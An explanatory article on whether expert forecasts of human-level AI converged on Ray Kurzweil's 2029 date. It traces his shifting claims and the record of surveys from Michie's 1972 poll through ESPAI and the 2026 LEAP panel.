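# Did expert forecasts of human-level AI converge on Ray Kurzweil's 2029 date?

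## What Kurzweil claims and what his 2029 date refers to

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognizing speech, and now works as a researcher at Google. He is best known for predicting that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029, and that by 2045 people will have merged with those machines and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold or more. He calls the second event the Singularity.

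The 2029 date comes from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*; ten years earlier he had given only a range, from the early 2020s to the late 2030s. He has kept to 2029 since. He reached it mostly by extrapolating the amount of computing that a dollar buys, which has grown exponentially since at least 1939. He estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, a level his graph reaches in 2029. Human-level AI would also need the right software, which he has argued would arrive on the same schedule. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a summary of his 2005 book, objects that he never expresses the software part of his argument in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

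Kurzweil also claims that AI experts first thought human-level machines were a century or several centuries away, and have since come round to his date. This is a claim about the history of expert opinion. Its truth doesn't depend on whether his prediction is right, so it can be checked without waiting for 2029.

Checking it takes three terms:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is an AI system that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Different writers draw the line in different places.
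- **The Turing test** goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. A human judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing said little about how long the conversation should last or how expert the judge should be, so versions differ greatly in difficulty.
- **The median date**, in a survey, is the middle respondent's year for a 50% chance of the event. For a single forecast distribution, it is the year by which the forecast gives 50%.

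Kurzweil uses "consensus", "median" and "average" more or less interchangeably when he talks about expert opinion, though they mean different things. Surveyors like medians because some respondents answer "never", which makes an average impossible to compute. But a median doesn't show that respondents agree. If the median is 2040, half the respondents gave 2040 or later, and some of them may have said 2100.

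### How the claim has changed

At a Techonomy conference debate in November 2016, transcribed in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, Kurzweil described how expert forecasts had changed since his 1999 book. He said Stanford held a conference on his prediction after the book, where a poll of AI experts produced an estimate of "hundreds of years, if ever" and a quarter thought it would never happen. By a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, he said, the consensus was 50 years. From these two data points he concluded only that "it was moving closer."

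A year later he added a third point, in a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. *Wired* ran an edited version in November 2017. Kurzweil said the consensus at a recent meeting on AI ethics at Asilomar in California had been "about 20 to 30 years". Counting from 2017, that means 2037 to 2047, so by his account the experts were getting closer to his date but were still 8 to 18 years beyond it. He described himself as "still more optimistic, but not by that much", and mentioned a growing group who found him too conservative.

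In September 2022, Kurzweil said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode that "AI experts now basically agree with me." As evidence, he cited a forecasting organization that he said had put the Turing test at 2042 a year earlier and at 2030 a few weeks before the interview. The name appears in the automatic transcript as "Meticulous", but he evidently meant Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of volunteers, who need not be AI experts. If the experts were still at 2042 in 2021, as he said, they cannot have fully agreed with him before about 2022. He had been describing the change in expert opinion for years before he added the claim of full agreement.

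Kurzweil has mostly kept the stronger wording. In June 2024, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalled that nobody at Stanford had expected human-level AI within 30 years, "but now everybody is saying that". A few minutes later he went further and said that most people now expected it before 2029, giving Elon Musk as his example. He was more careful at a trade show in Barcelona in March 2025, where he claimed only that "some" people expected AGI sooner than he did, according to the transcripts collected in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). His own date has not changed. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report published by itmania.hu in September 2026, still gives it as around 2029.

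Kurzweil's account of the beginning of the story has also changed. In 2016 and 2017 he said the Stanford experts had predicted "hundreds of years", but from 2022 on he usually says a hundred. The share who said "never" falls from 25% to 20%, and the audience is about a thousand people in one telling and several hundred in another. He is least consistent about the remaining 80%. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he says they thought human-level AI would happen, but not in their lifetimes. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* he says they thought it would take at least 100 years. A 40-year-old who expected it in 60 years would fit the first description but not the second. *AI Utopia or dystopia?* (Rose, 2023) quotes him as saying that the poll "has been taken every year since 1999". The 2016 and 2017 tellings don't mention an annual poll, and the later figures in them come from separate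 conferences.

Most of these are spoken recollections of an event two decades earlier, so small mismatches are to be expected. The change from "hundreds of years" to "a hundred years" matters more, because it affects how much the experts are supposed to have changed their forecasts.

### What the 2024 book says

The claim is narrower in print. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that in 1999 "many observers thought this milestone would never be reached", and that until recently the field considered his projection extremely optimistic. He cites one survey as evidence of what experts thought, from 2018, with an aggregate prediction of around 2060. The Metaculus consensus hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s while he was writing early drafts. By May 2022 it "exactly agreed with me on the 2029 date", and it has since fluctuated to as early as 2026. He jokes that this puts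 him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

The passage gives no figure of a century or more. The only expert survey it cites gives a date about three decades after Kurzweil's. He reports that Metaculus agrees with him, but does not write in the passage that AI experts have settled on 2029. A reader could easily think he had, because the text moves straight from the expert survey to the website's forecasts, as if both had polled the same group. Part of the apparent jump from 2060 to 2029 may come from changing who is asked. On the podcast, Kurzweil described the Metaculus numbers as the views of AI experts.

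### What 2029 is a date for

By his own account, Kurzweil originally predicted in 1999 that by 2029 an AI would pass a Turing test, communicating by text in a way nobody could distinguish from a human. He always meant the test to show more than conversational ability. In his 2005 book, as quoted by AI Impacts, he writes that passing it indicates "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans".

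Through the 2010s, Kurzweil used the word "valid" to tie the Turing test to human-level intelligence. In a 2016 debate, he said a machine could not pass a valid Turing test with "cute natural language processing tricks", because the test called for the full range of human intelligence. When the moderator asked him what exactly the target was, he answered: "Computers achieving the full range of human intelligence." He said this was only a stepping stone to the Singularity. The term AGI came from an audience member the following year. In *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics*, an edited transcript by Thompson (2017), the audience member describes him as predicting artificial general intelligence in 12 years, and he takes the question without correcting it.

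Kurzweil broadened his definition in 2024, when he told Science Friday that his 1999 prediction had covered AGI as well as the Turing test, and that AGI meant "a computer can do anything a human can do". In an October 2024 podcast, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he explained that a human-level machine would do whatever any human can do, as well or better, and not just match a typical person. In conversations in 2025 and 2026 he has described AGI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from all of them, a standard no human has ever met.

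Kurzweil has kept the same date while expanding his description of the target from a text conversation that an ordinary adult could hold to a range of expertise that no person has. He argued in 2016 that a machine that understood language as well as people do would go on to surpass them, because it could read billions of pages at that level. In the 2024 book, he similarly argues that by the time an AI can pass the test, it will be so far beyond the best humans in most fields that it will have to hide its abilities, since solving any math problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. On this view, AI would meet all the definitions at about the same time, so it hardly matters which one he uses.

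That could be right, but it is a further prediction. A system might be excellent at science but unable to pass for a person because nobody had trained it to. Or it could keep up a human persona for hours but be unable to do most people's jobs, many of which involve more than producing text. This difference is important to the history of expert opinion because a forecaster can, without contradiction, give 2029 for a hard Turing test and a much later year for a machine that does everything humans do.

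### The wager with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil cannot easily loosen one version of the target, because he has a bet on it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit devoted to long-term thinking, administers the bet.

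The rules, published by Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are demanding. A committee of three, made up of one member from each side and one from the middle ground, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge then chats by text with the computer and with each of the foils, for two hours apiece. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The candidates may invent whatever life stories they like. At the end the computer has to clear two bars:

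1. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
2. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils. A computer ranked 2, 3 and 3 has a median of 3, so it succeeds only if two of the real people have medians of 3 or lower.

All this makes up one trial, and a full session has at least three. The committee decides details the rules leave open, such as how many trials the computer must win. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

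Language models had passed some Turing tests by 2025, but in conversations lasting only minutes. Two hours gives a judge far more room to build a long chain of reasoning, return to something said an hour earlier, or probe for the particular mistakes that machines make. A short test in which the judge only has to say "human" or "machine" also has no equivalent of the second bar. A pass in someone else's experiment does not count, because the wager's own committee has to run the session.

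Kurzweil has not loosened the terms of the Turing test to claim an early win. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman was credited with passing in 2014, he posted a transcript of his own chat with it and found the chatbot lacking. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he said 15 minutes was too short for the test and asked for several hours and a judge who is "fairly sophisticated" about what computers can and cannot do. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have put his chance of winning at 85%.

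### Four premises

Kurzweil's story about the experts combines four premises, and each could be true or false without the others.

1. **Experts began at a century or more.** This rests on his recollection of the Stanford poll, which he has reported both as a hundred years and as hundreds.
2. **They moved steadily toward 2029.** His own figures make this doubtful. Fifty years from 2006 is 2056, and 20 to 30 years from 2017 is 2037 to 2047, but the 2018 survey in his book says 2060, which is later than either.
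3. **They are now at about 2029.** The evidence he gives is mostly Metaculus, so the question is whether AI researchers say the same when somebody asks them directly.
4. **They were dating the same event as he was.** If the experts had in mind machines that can do every human job, and he had in mind a machine that can pass for a person in a long chat, then even identical years would not amount to agreement.

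## What experts said around 2000 and 2006

The first premise, that experts began at a century or more, depends on a poll that Kurzweil remembers from a conference at Stanford. His recollections of it differ:

| Telling | Year of conference | Attendance | Experts' estimate | Share saying "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techonomy debate, 2016 | After his 1999 book | – | Hundreds of years, if ever | 25% |
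| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2022 | 1999 | – | 100 years on average | 20% |
| Science Friday, 2024 | – | About 1,000 | 100 years on average, several hundred for some | Nobody |
| Barcelona trade show, 2025 | 2000 | Several hundred | 100 years | About 20% |

All four versions are Kurzweil's own words. The last comes from the transcripts collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, where he says about 80% of the experts agreed AGI would arrive, and the 20% is the remainder. Nine months earlier, he had told Science Friday that everybody agreed it would happen.

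### The Stanford symposium

The best match for Kurzweil's conference is a public symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", which Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized at Stanford on April 1, 2000. This match is an inference from the place, date, subject and crowd size.

Three days before the symposium, Engelbart forwarded its official announcement to a mailing list (*Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, 2000). The announcement describes the symposium as a response to two books from 1999, one by Kurzweil and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. This supports Kurzweil's recollection that his book prompted the conference, although the announcement also credits Moravec's. The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms. The panelists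 were the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, who invented genetic programming. Only about half of the eight worked on anything close to AI.

An attendee's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), puts the overflow crowd at 700 to 800, which is consistent with both "several hundred" and "about a thousand". But the event was free and open to anyone, so if anyone did poll the room, most votes probably came from interested members of the public.

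The people on stage were not a fair sample of experts either. According to the attendee, Hofstadter admitted he had "stacked the day's deck". He had invited people who already assumed machines might have something like sentience, because he didn't want to spend the afternoon debating whether AI could be conscious.

Their dates were correspondingly early. In a talk transcribed by organism.earth, Moravec described four generations of robots, the first comparable to a lizard and the last able to reason abstractly. He expected this to take "about the same time scale as the speakers have all been talking about", which he put at 30 or even 40 years. Counting from 2000, that means 2030 to 2040. Kurzweil said in Barcelona that he was the only person at the conference who expected human-level AI by 2029. If he meant the conference where Moravec gave this talk, Moravec's date might have been only a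 year later than his. Holland was more cautious. The attendee's impression was that he thought AI had reached an impasse and needed a new breakthrough.

No poll is mentioned in the announced program, the attendee's long report, or Kelly's own contribution, which he published as The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* One may still have taken place, since the last third of the program was for audience participation and a show of hands could easily have gone unrecorded. A recording might settle the matter. According to the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's* put the debate on the web. Kurzweil may also have another event in mind. The attendee calls the symposium the second in an impromptu series, so Kurzweil may be remembering the first, or confusing several meetings.

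### An earlier poll, from 1972

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil said the Stanford poll was "really the first time that AI experts worldwide were polled on this prediction". That is hard to refute if he meant only his 2029 date, since nobody could have asked about it before he published it. But almost three decades earlier, researchers had asked experts when human-level AI would arrive.

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported on a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Donald Michie was a leading British AI researcher, based in Edinburgh. One question asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". Michie published the answers only as a graph, and the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial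 Intelligence*, read these numbers from it:

| Years until human-level AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 50 | 19 |
| More than 50 | 25 |

Müller and Bostrom label the numbers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely to be head counts from a group of 67. If so, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. About 40% chose "more than 50", and the poll doesn't show how much longer they meant. The method is also unclear, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is uncertain whether Michie ran the poll himself.

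In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) also asked AI experts when various hypothetical AI products would arrive. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, writes that Michie's poll came three decades before any other that AI Impacts knew of. The list of surveys in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* has no entries between 1972 and 2005, including for 1999 and 2000. An informal vote at a conference might not have been listed, so its absence is only weak evidence against Kurzweil's story.

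The 1972 poll is a bigger problem for the idea that experts started out at a century, because most of Michie's respondents gave 50 years or less. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* records even more optimistic forecasts from some famous researchers. In 1965 Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within 20 years, and I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. If AI researchers did think in 2000 that human-level AI was a century away, they had become more pessimistic since the 1970s, and some of their later movement toward Kurzweil was a return to the field's earlier views.

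### The poll at Dartmouth in 2006

Kurzweil's second data point is easier to check. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark the 50th anniversary of the summer workshop that launched the field. The organizers put multiple-choice questions to the audience, who answered on wireless voting devices. They didn't publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them and printed a selection. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence":

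| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Only 23 of the 123 voters at this meeting chose a date within 50 years, and more than twice as many said "never", though Kurzweil says the consensus was 50 years. Even without the "never" votes, two thirds of the voters chose more than 50 years. The share who said "never" is also about double the 20% he usually gives for Stanford, so these two data points don't show experts "moving closer", as he put it in 2016.

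Kurzweil's "50 years" may come from a different question. The organizers also asked when we would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 44 chose a date within 50 years, which puts the median almost exactly at 50 years. On a similar question about the brain's architecture, 51 of 110 chose a date within 50 years. Kurzweil could easily have treated these answers as forecasts of human-level AI. At Stanford, Moravec had described reverse-engineering the brain as Kurzweil's favored route to machine intelligence. But knowing enough about the brain to build a simulation is not the same as having built one, and voters were much more pessimistic when asked about the machine itself.

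The main result calls for some caution because "every aspect of human intelligence" is a demanding target. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites a warning from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that some voters may have thought the phrase included consciousness. Someone who believed that machines could do every human job but never feel anything might have voted "never".

It is also unclear how expert the voters were. Muehlhauser thinks many were probably students. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes them as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers. Müller, who was there, recalls many prominent researchers, a group of graduate students funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, and a few theoreticians.

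The senior figures disagreed. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Oliver Selfridge, another veteran of the 1956 workshop, expected computers to still fall short by then. Kurzweil told the meeting that AI would be able to pass a Turing test within 25 years, and many attendees disagreed.

### Other polls before 2012

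The other polls from these years gave earlier dates than AI@50, with one exception. In 2005 the sociologist William Bainbridge reported on a survey of contributors to a series of technology reports (summarized in AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*). In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein ran an open online poll. In 2009 Goertzel and colleagues questioned participants at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who work directly on general intelligence. Two more polls followed in 2011, one at a conference in Oxford and one at AGI-11, part of the same series as AGI-09.

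| Poll | Respondents | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts, few of them in AI | Machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | Median 2085 |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | Most said within 50 years |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 participants | AI passes a Turing test | Median date 2040 |
| Oxford, January 2011 | 35 participants | Human-level machine intelligence | Median date 2050 |
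| AGI-11, August 2011 | 60 participants | AGI | Nearly half said before 2030 |

Bainbridge's respondents estimated 80 years, the closest to the century Kurzweil cites, but most of them were not AI researchers. The AGI-11 result, from Timelines Wiki, fits his account least well. By 2011, nearly half the people at that specialist conference already expected AGI by about his date, whereas he describes experts as coming round to it only much later.

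These conferences have a strong selection effect, so the people who attend differ from the group they are taken to represent. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible is unlikely to attend a conference about building it. The gap between AI@50 and AGI-09 is therefore poor evidence that opinion shifted between 2006 and 2009, since the two groups would probably have disagreed just as much if polled on the same day.

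The surveys also asked different questions. AI@50 asked about every aspect of human intelligence, while the 2040 date from AGI-09 is for a Turing test. Goertzel and colleagues also asked about other milestones, and Müller and Bostrom report median dates of 2030 for passing a third-grade exam and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. Respondents disagreed on the order. One thought Nobel-quality work would come before the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human. Kurzweil makes the same point about hiding abilities in his 2024 book. Respondents were also not very sure of their dates. For the Turing test, the median respondent in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gave a 10% chance by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2075.

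None of these polls has a median that is clearly a century or more away, but AI@50's might be, because its "more than 50 years" option had no upper limit. Fifty people chose that option and another 50 voted "never". If just 12 of the first group had a century or more in mind, which seems quite likely, the median was at least a century. Kurzweil's figure is therefore believable as a description of a mainstream AI audience in the 2000s, even if nobody can confirm the Stanford poll. It doesn't describe the researchers of 1972 or the people who were trying to build AGI. The best evidence for it comes from 2006, by which time, in his account, experts had already lowered their estimate to 50 years.

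## What surveys of AI researchers found from 2012 to 2026

From 2012 on, surveys of AI experts became larger, and one series asked researchers almost the same question several times. These surveys are much better evidence than a show of hands at a conference for whether experts' forecasts moved steadily toward 2029 and whether they now match it. The forecast date for human-level AI moved later, barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. It did not come within ten years of Kurzweil's date in any of the large surveys.

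### How the median date moved

Müller and Bostrom, who preserved the Dartmouth votes, ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They wanted to avoid loaded terms like "artificial general intelligence", so they coined a new one, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and thought such a machine could very likely pass a classic Turing test. That makes their target fairly close to Kurzweil's original one. They asked by what year respondents saw a 50% chance of it:

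| Group | Answered | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

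The combined date of 2040 owes a lot to the AGI conferences, whose attendees made up 42% of the respondents. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that people who work on general intelligence might be predisposed to expect it early. The most-cited authors gave 2050. (A summary table in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* has 2040 for them, but its dates for that group are identical to those for all respondents, so this looks like a copying error.)

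Respondents also disagreed widely. The average answer was 2081, four decades after the median, because some people chose dates centuries away. Seven respondents said the chance would never reach 50%, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the average.

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts began the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. ESPAI borrowed the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three estimates, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The surveyors fit a curve to each person's estimates and average the curves. The median date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the middle respondent's answer.

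The first wave had 352 respondents, 21% of those invited. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they put HLMI 45 years away, in 2061. This is probably the 2018 survey that Kurzweil cites in his 2024 book, since the journal version came out in 2018. If so, the survey he cites predates the 2017 Asilomar meeting, which he describes as more optimistic.

The next survey, in 2022, had 738 respondents and produced a forecast date of 2059. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noted that the expected wait had shrunk by about eight years since 2016, from 45 years to 37. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier. AI Impacts later cleaned the data and corrected the 2022 date to 2060, which reduced the shift to one year.

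*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported on a separate survey from 2019, between these two waves. It surveyed authors at two of the same conferences. About 20% of those contacted replied, and 296 responses were usable. The median date was 2060 for machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

A big change came with the 2023 wave. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, and the date for HLMI fell to 2047. The table shows how far each survey was from Kurzweil's date:

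| Survey | Respondents | Target | Median date | Years after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 11 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 | 31 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2059 | 30 |
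| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 18 |

The gap was smallest in the oldest of these surveys, so it did not shrink steadily. The 2013 and 2016 surveys had different respondents and different forecasting targets, so the jump from 11 years to 32 doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic between those years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that its definition is more demanding than earlier ones and so should produce later dates.

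To see whether individual researchers had changed their minds, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, using the 2016 wording. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, further from Kurzweil's. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that researchers were becoming more pessimistic, but it doesn't support the idea that they were moving toward 2029 in those years.

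The 2023 jump is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two answered much like the others. The obvious explanation is AI progress in the year before the survey, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Oddly, respondents changed their forecasts for specific abilities much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those dates moved later.

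Researchers did not come to agree with each other either. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower confidence band in their 2023 graph reflects the larger sample, not "respondents' predictions converging". Of the respondents asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

The 2023 respondents took early dates seriously, but thought Kurzweil's 2029 date was probably wrong. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and therefore at least a 10% chance by 2029.

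AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of its survey in late 2024. The 2047 date from the 2023 wave was still the usual reference point for researchers' views in April 2026, when the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cited it.

### Two of Kurzweil's statements about the polls

In 2017 Kurzweil said that the consensus at Asilomar was "about 20 to 30 years" until human-level AI, or 2037 to 2047. Months earlier, ESPAI respondents had said 45 years, or about 2061. In Walsh's survey, published in 2017, the median date was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. If Kurzweil described the consensus accurately, people at Asilomar expected human-level AI 14 to 24 years sooner than the ESPAI respondents did. ESPAI forecasts did not reach 2047, the late end of his range, until 2023.

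His statement that the Stanford poll "has been taken every year since 1999" fits the record even less well. ESPAI took place in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys of human-level AI timelines in the half century from 1972, run by different people with different questions. They also noticed that the forecasts had shifted later. Most of the surveys had aggregate dates between 2035 and 2050, but from 2016 on most fell between 2040 and 2070, so up to about 2020 expert forecasts were moving away from 2029.

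### How wording changes the date

ESPAI also shows how much experts' forecasts can depend on the question. In each wave, AI Impacts asked most respondents about HLMI and a smaller, randomly chosen group about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a difference of 69 years.

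This is strange, because the two events are nearly the same. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, it's hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) could be automated, then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or ignored the instruction about adoption. Finally, only the HLMI question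 included the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) hasn't moved steadily either. It went from about 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023.

An even smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. A consistent forecaster would give the same forecast both ways. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, and the second put it in 2057. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

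By 2024 Kurzweil was describing AGI as a computer that "can do anything a human can do", which could mean every task or every job. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a forecast 18 years later than his 2029 date for every task, and 87 years later for every job. The smallest gap was still 11 years, and it came from the version of the question that gave researchers fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years.

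### How the choice of experts changes the date

Two polls from 2018 gave very different results. For his book of interviews *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford asked prominent figures in AI when there would be a 50% chance of AGI. The average of the 18 dates he received was 2099, and the earliest was Kurzweil's. At a conference on human-level AI in Prague, 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years, or by 2028.

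Part of the difference may arise because a few very late answers can raise an average a lot. But most of it is probably a selection effect, as at the AGI conferences. Ford picked well-known people, many of whom had built their careers on narrower problems.

The apparent trend in polls like these depends on which ones are compared. Experts seem to converge rapidly on Kurzweil's date between the Dartmouth audience of 2006 and the Prague poll, but to move away from it between the AGI researchers of 2009 and Ford's poll.

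This problem affects ESPAI less because AI Impacts writes to every author it can find at the chosen venues. It keeps the invitation vague, and in 2023 it paid respondents $50. Still, most people don't reply, and those who do aren't perfectly representative. In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The regional difference was larger in 2016, when Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

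### What experts said in spring 2026

The most recent survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has questioned AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers since 2025. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate shorter-range forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

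The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This is easier than ESPAI's target in one respect, because it leaves out physical work, but the system has to beat very good professionals, not just average ones. The institute also asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it does. Panelists might take a while to recognize AGI, which would make these dates a little later than dates for AGI itself.

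The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is 21 years after Kurzweil's, and counting the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century makes the gap larger. For the overall chance to be 50%, the chance conditional on the panel agreeing this century has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is roughly 2057. This is only an estimate, because the median probability and the median year may come from different experts and so don't combine exactly. The same calculation gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by 2029 must be lower.

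The difference between ESPAI's 2047 date in 2023 and LEAP's 2057 date in 2026 doesn't show that experts pushed back their forecasts, because LEAP's experts come from more fields and answered a different question. On the one question LEAP repeated, experts came to expect a larger impact from AI. In mid-2025 and again in Wave 8, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank among historical technologies, on a ten-level scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

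### The record of underestimating AI

These dates may be unreliable, because expert panels have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY). Experts underestimated progress again in LEAP's fourth wave, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025 the median expert thought the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

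In Wave 8, one forecast for the end of 2026 nearly came true before the survey closed. Panelists predicted results on a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

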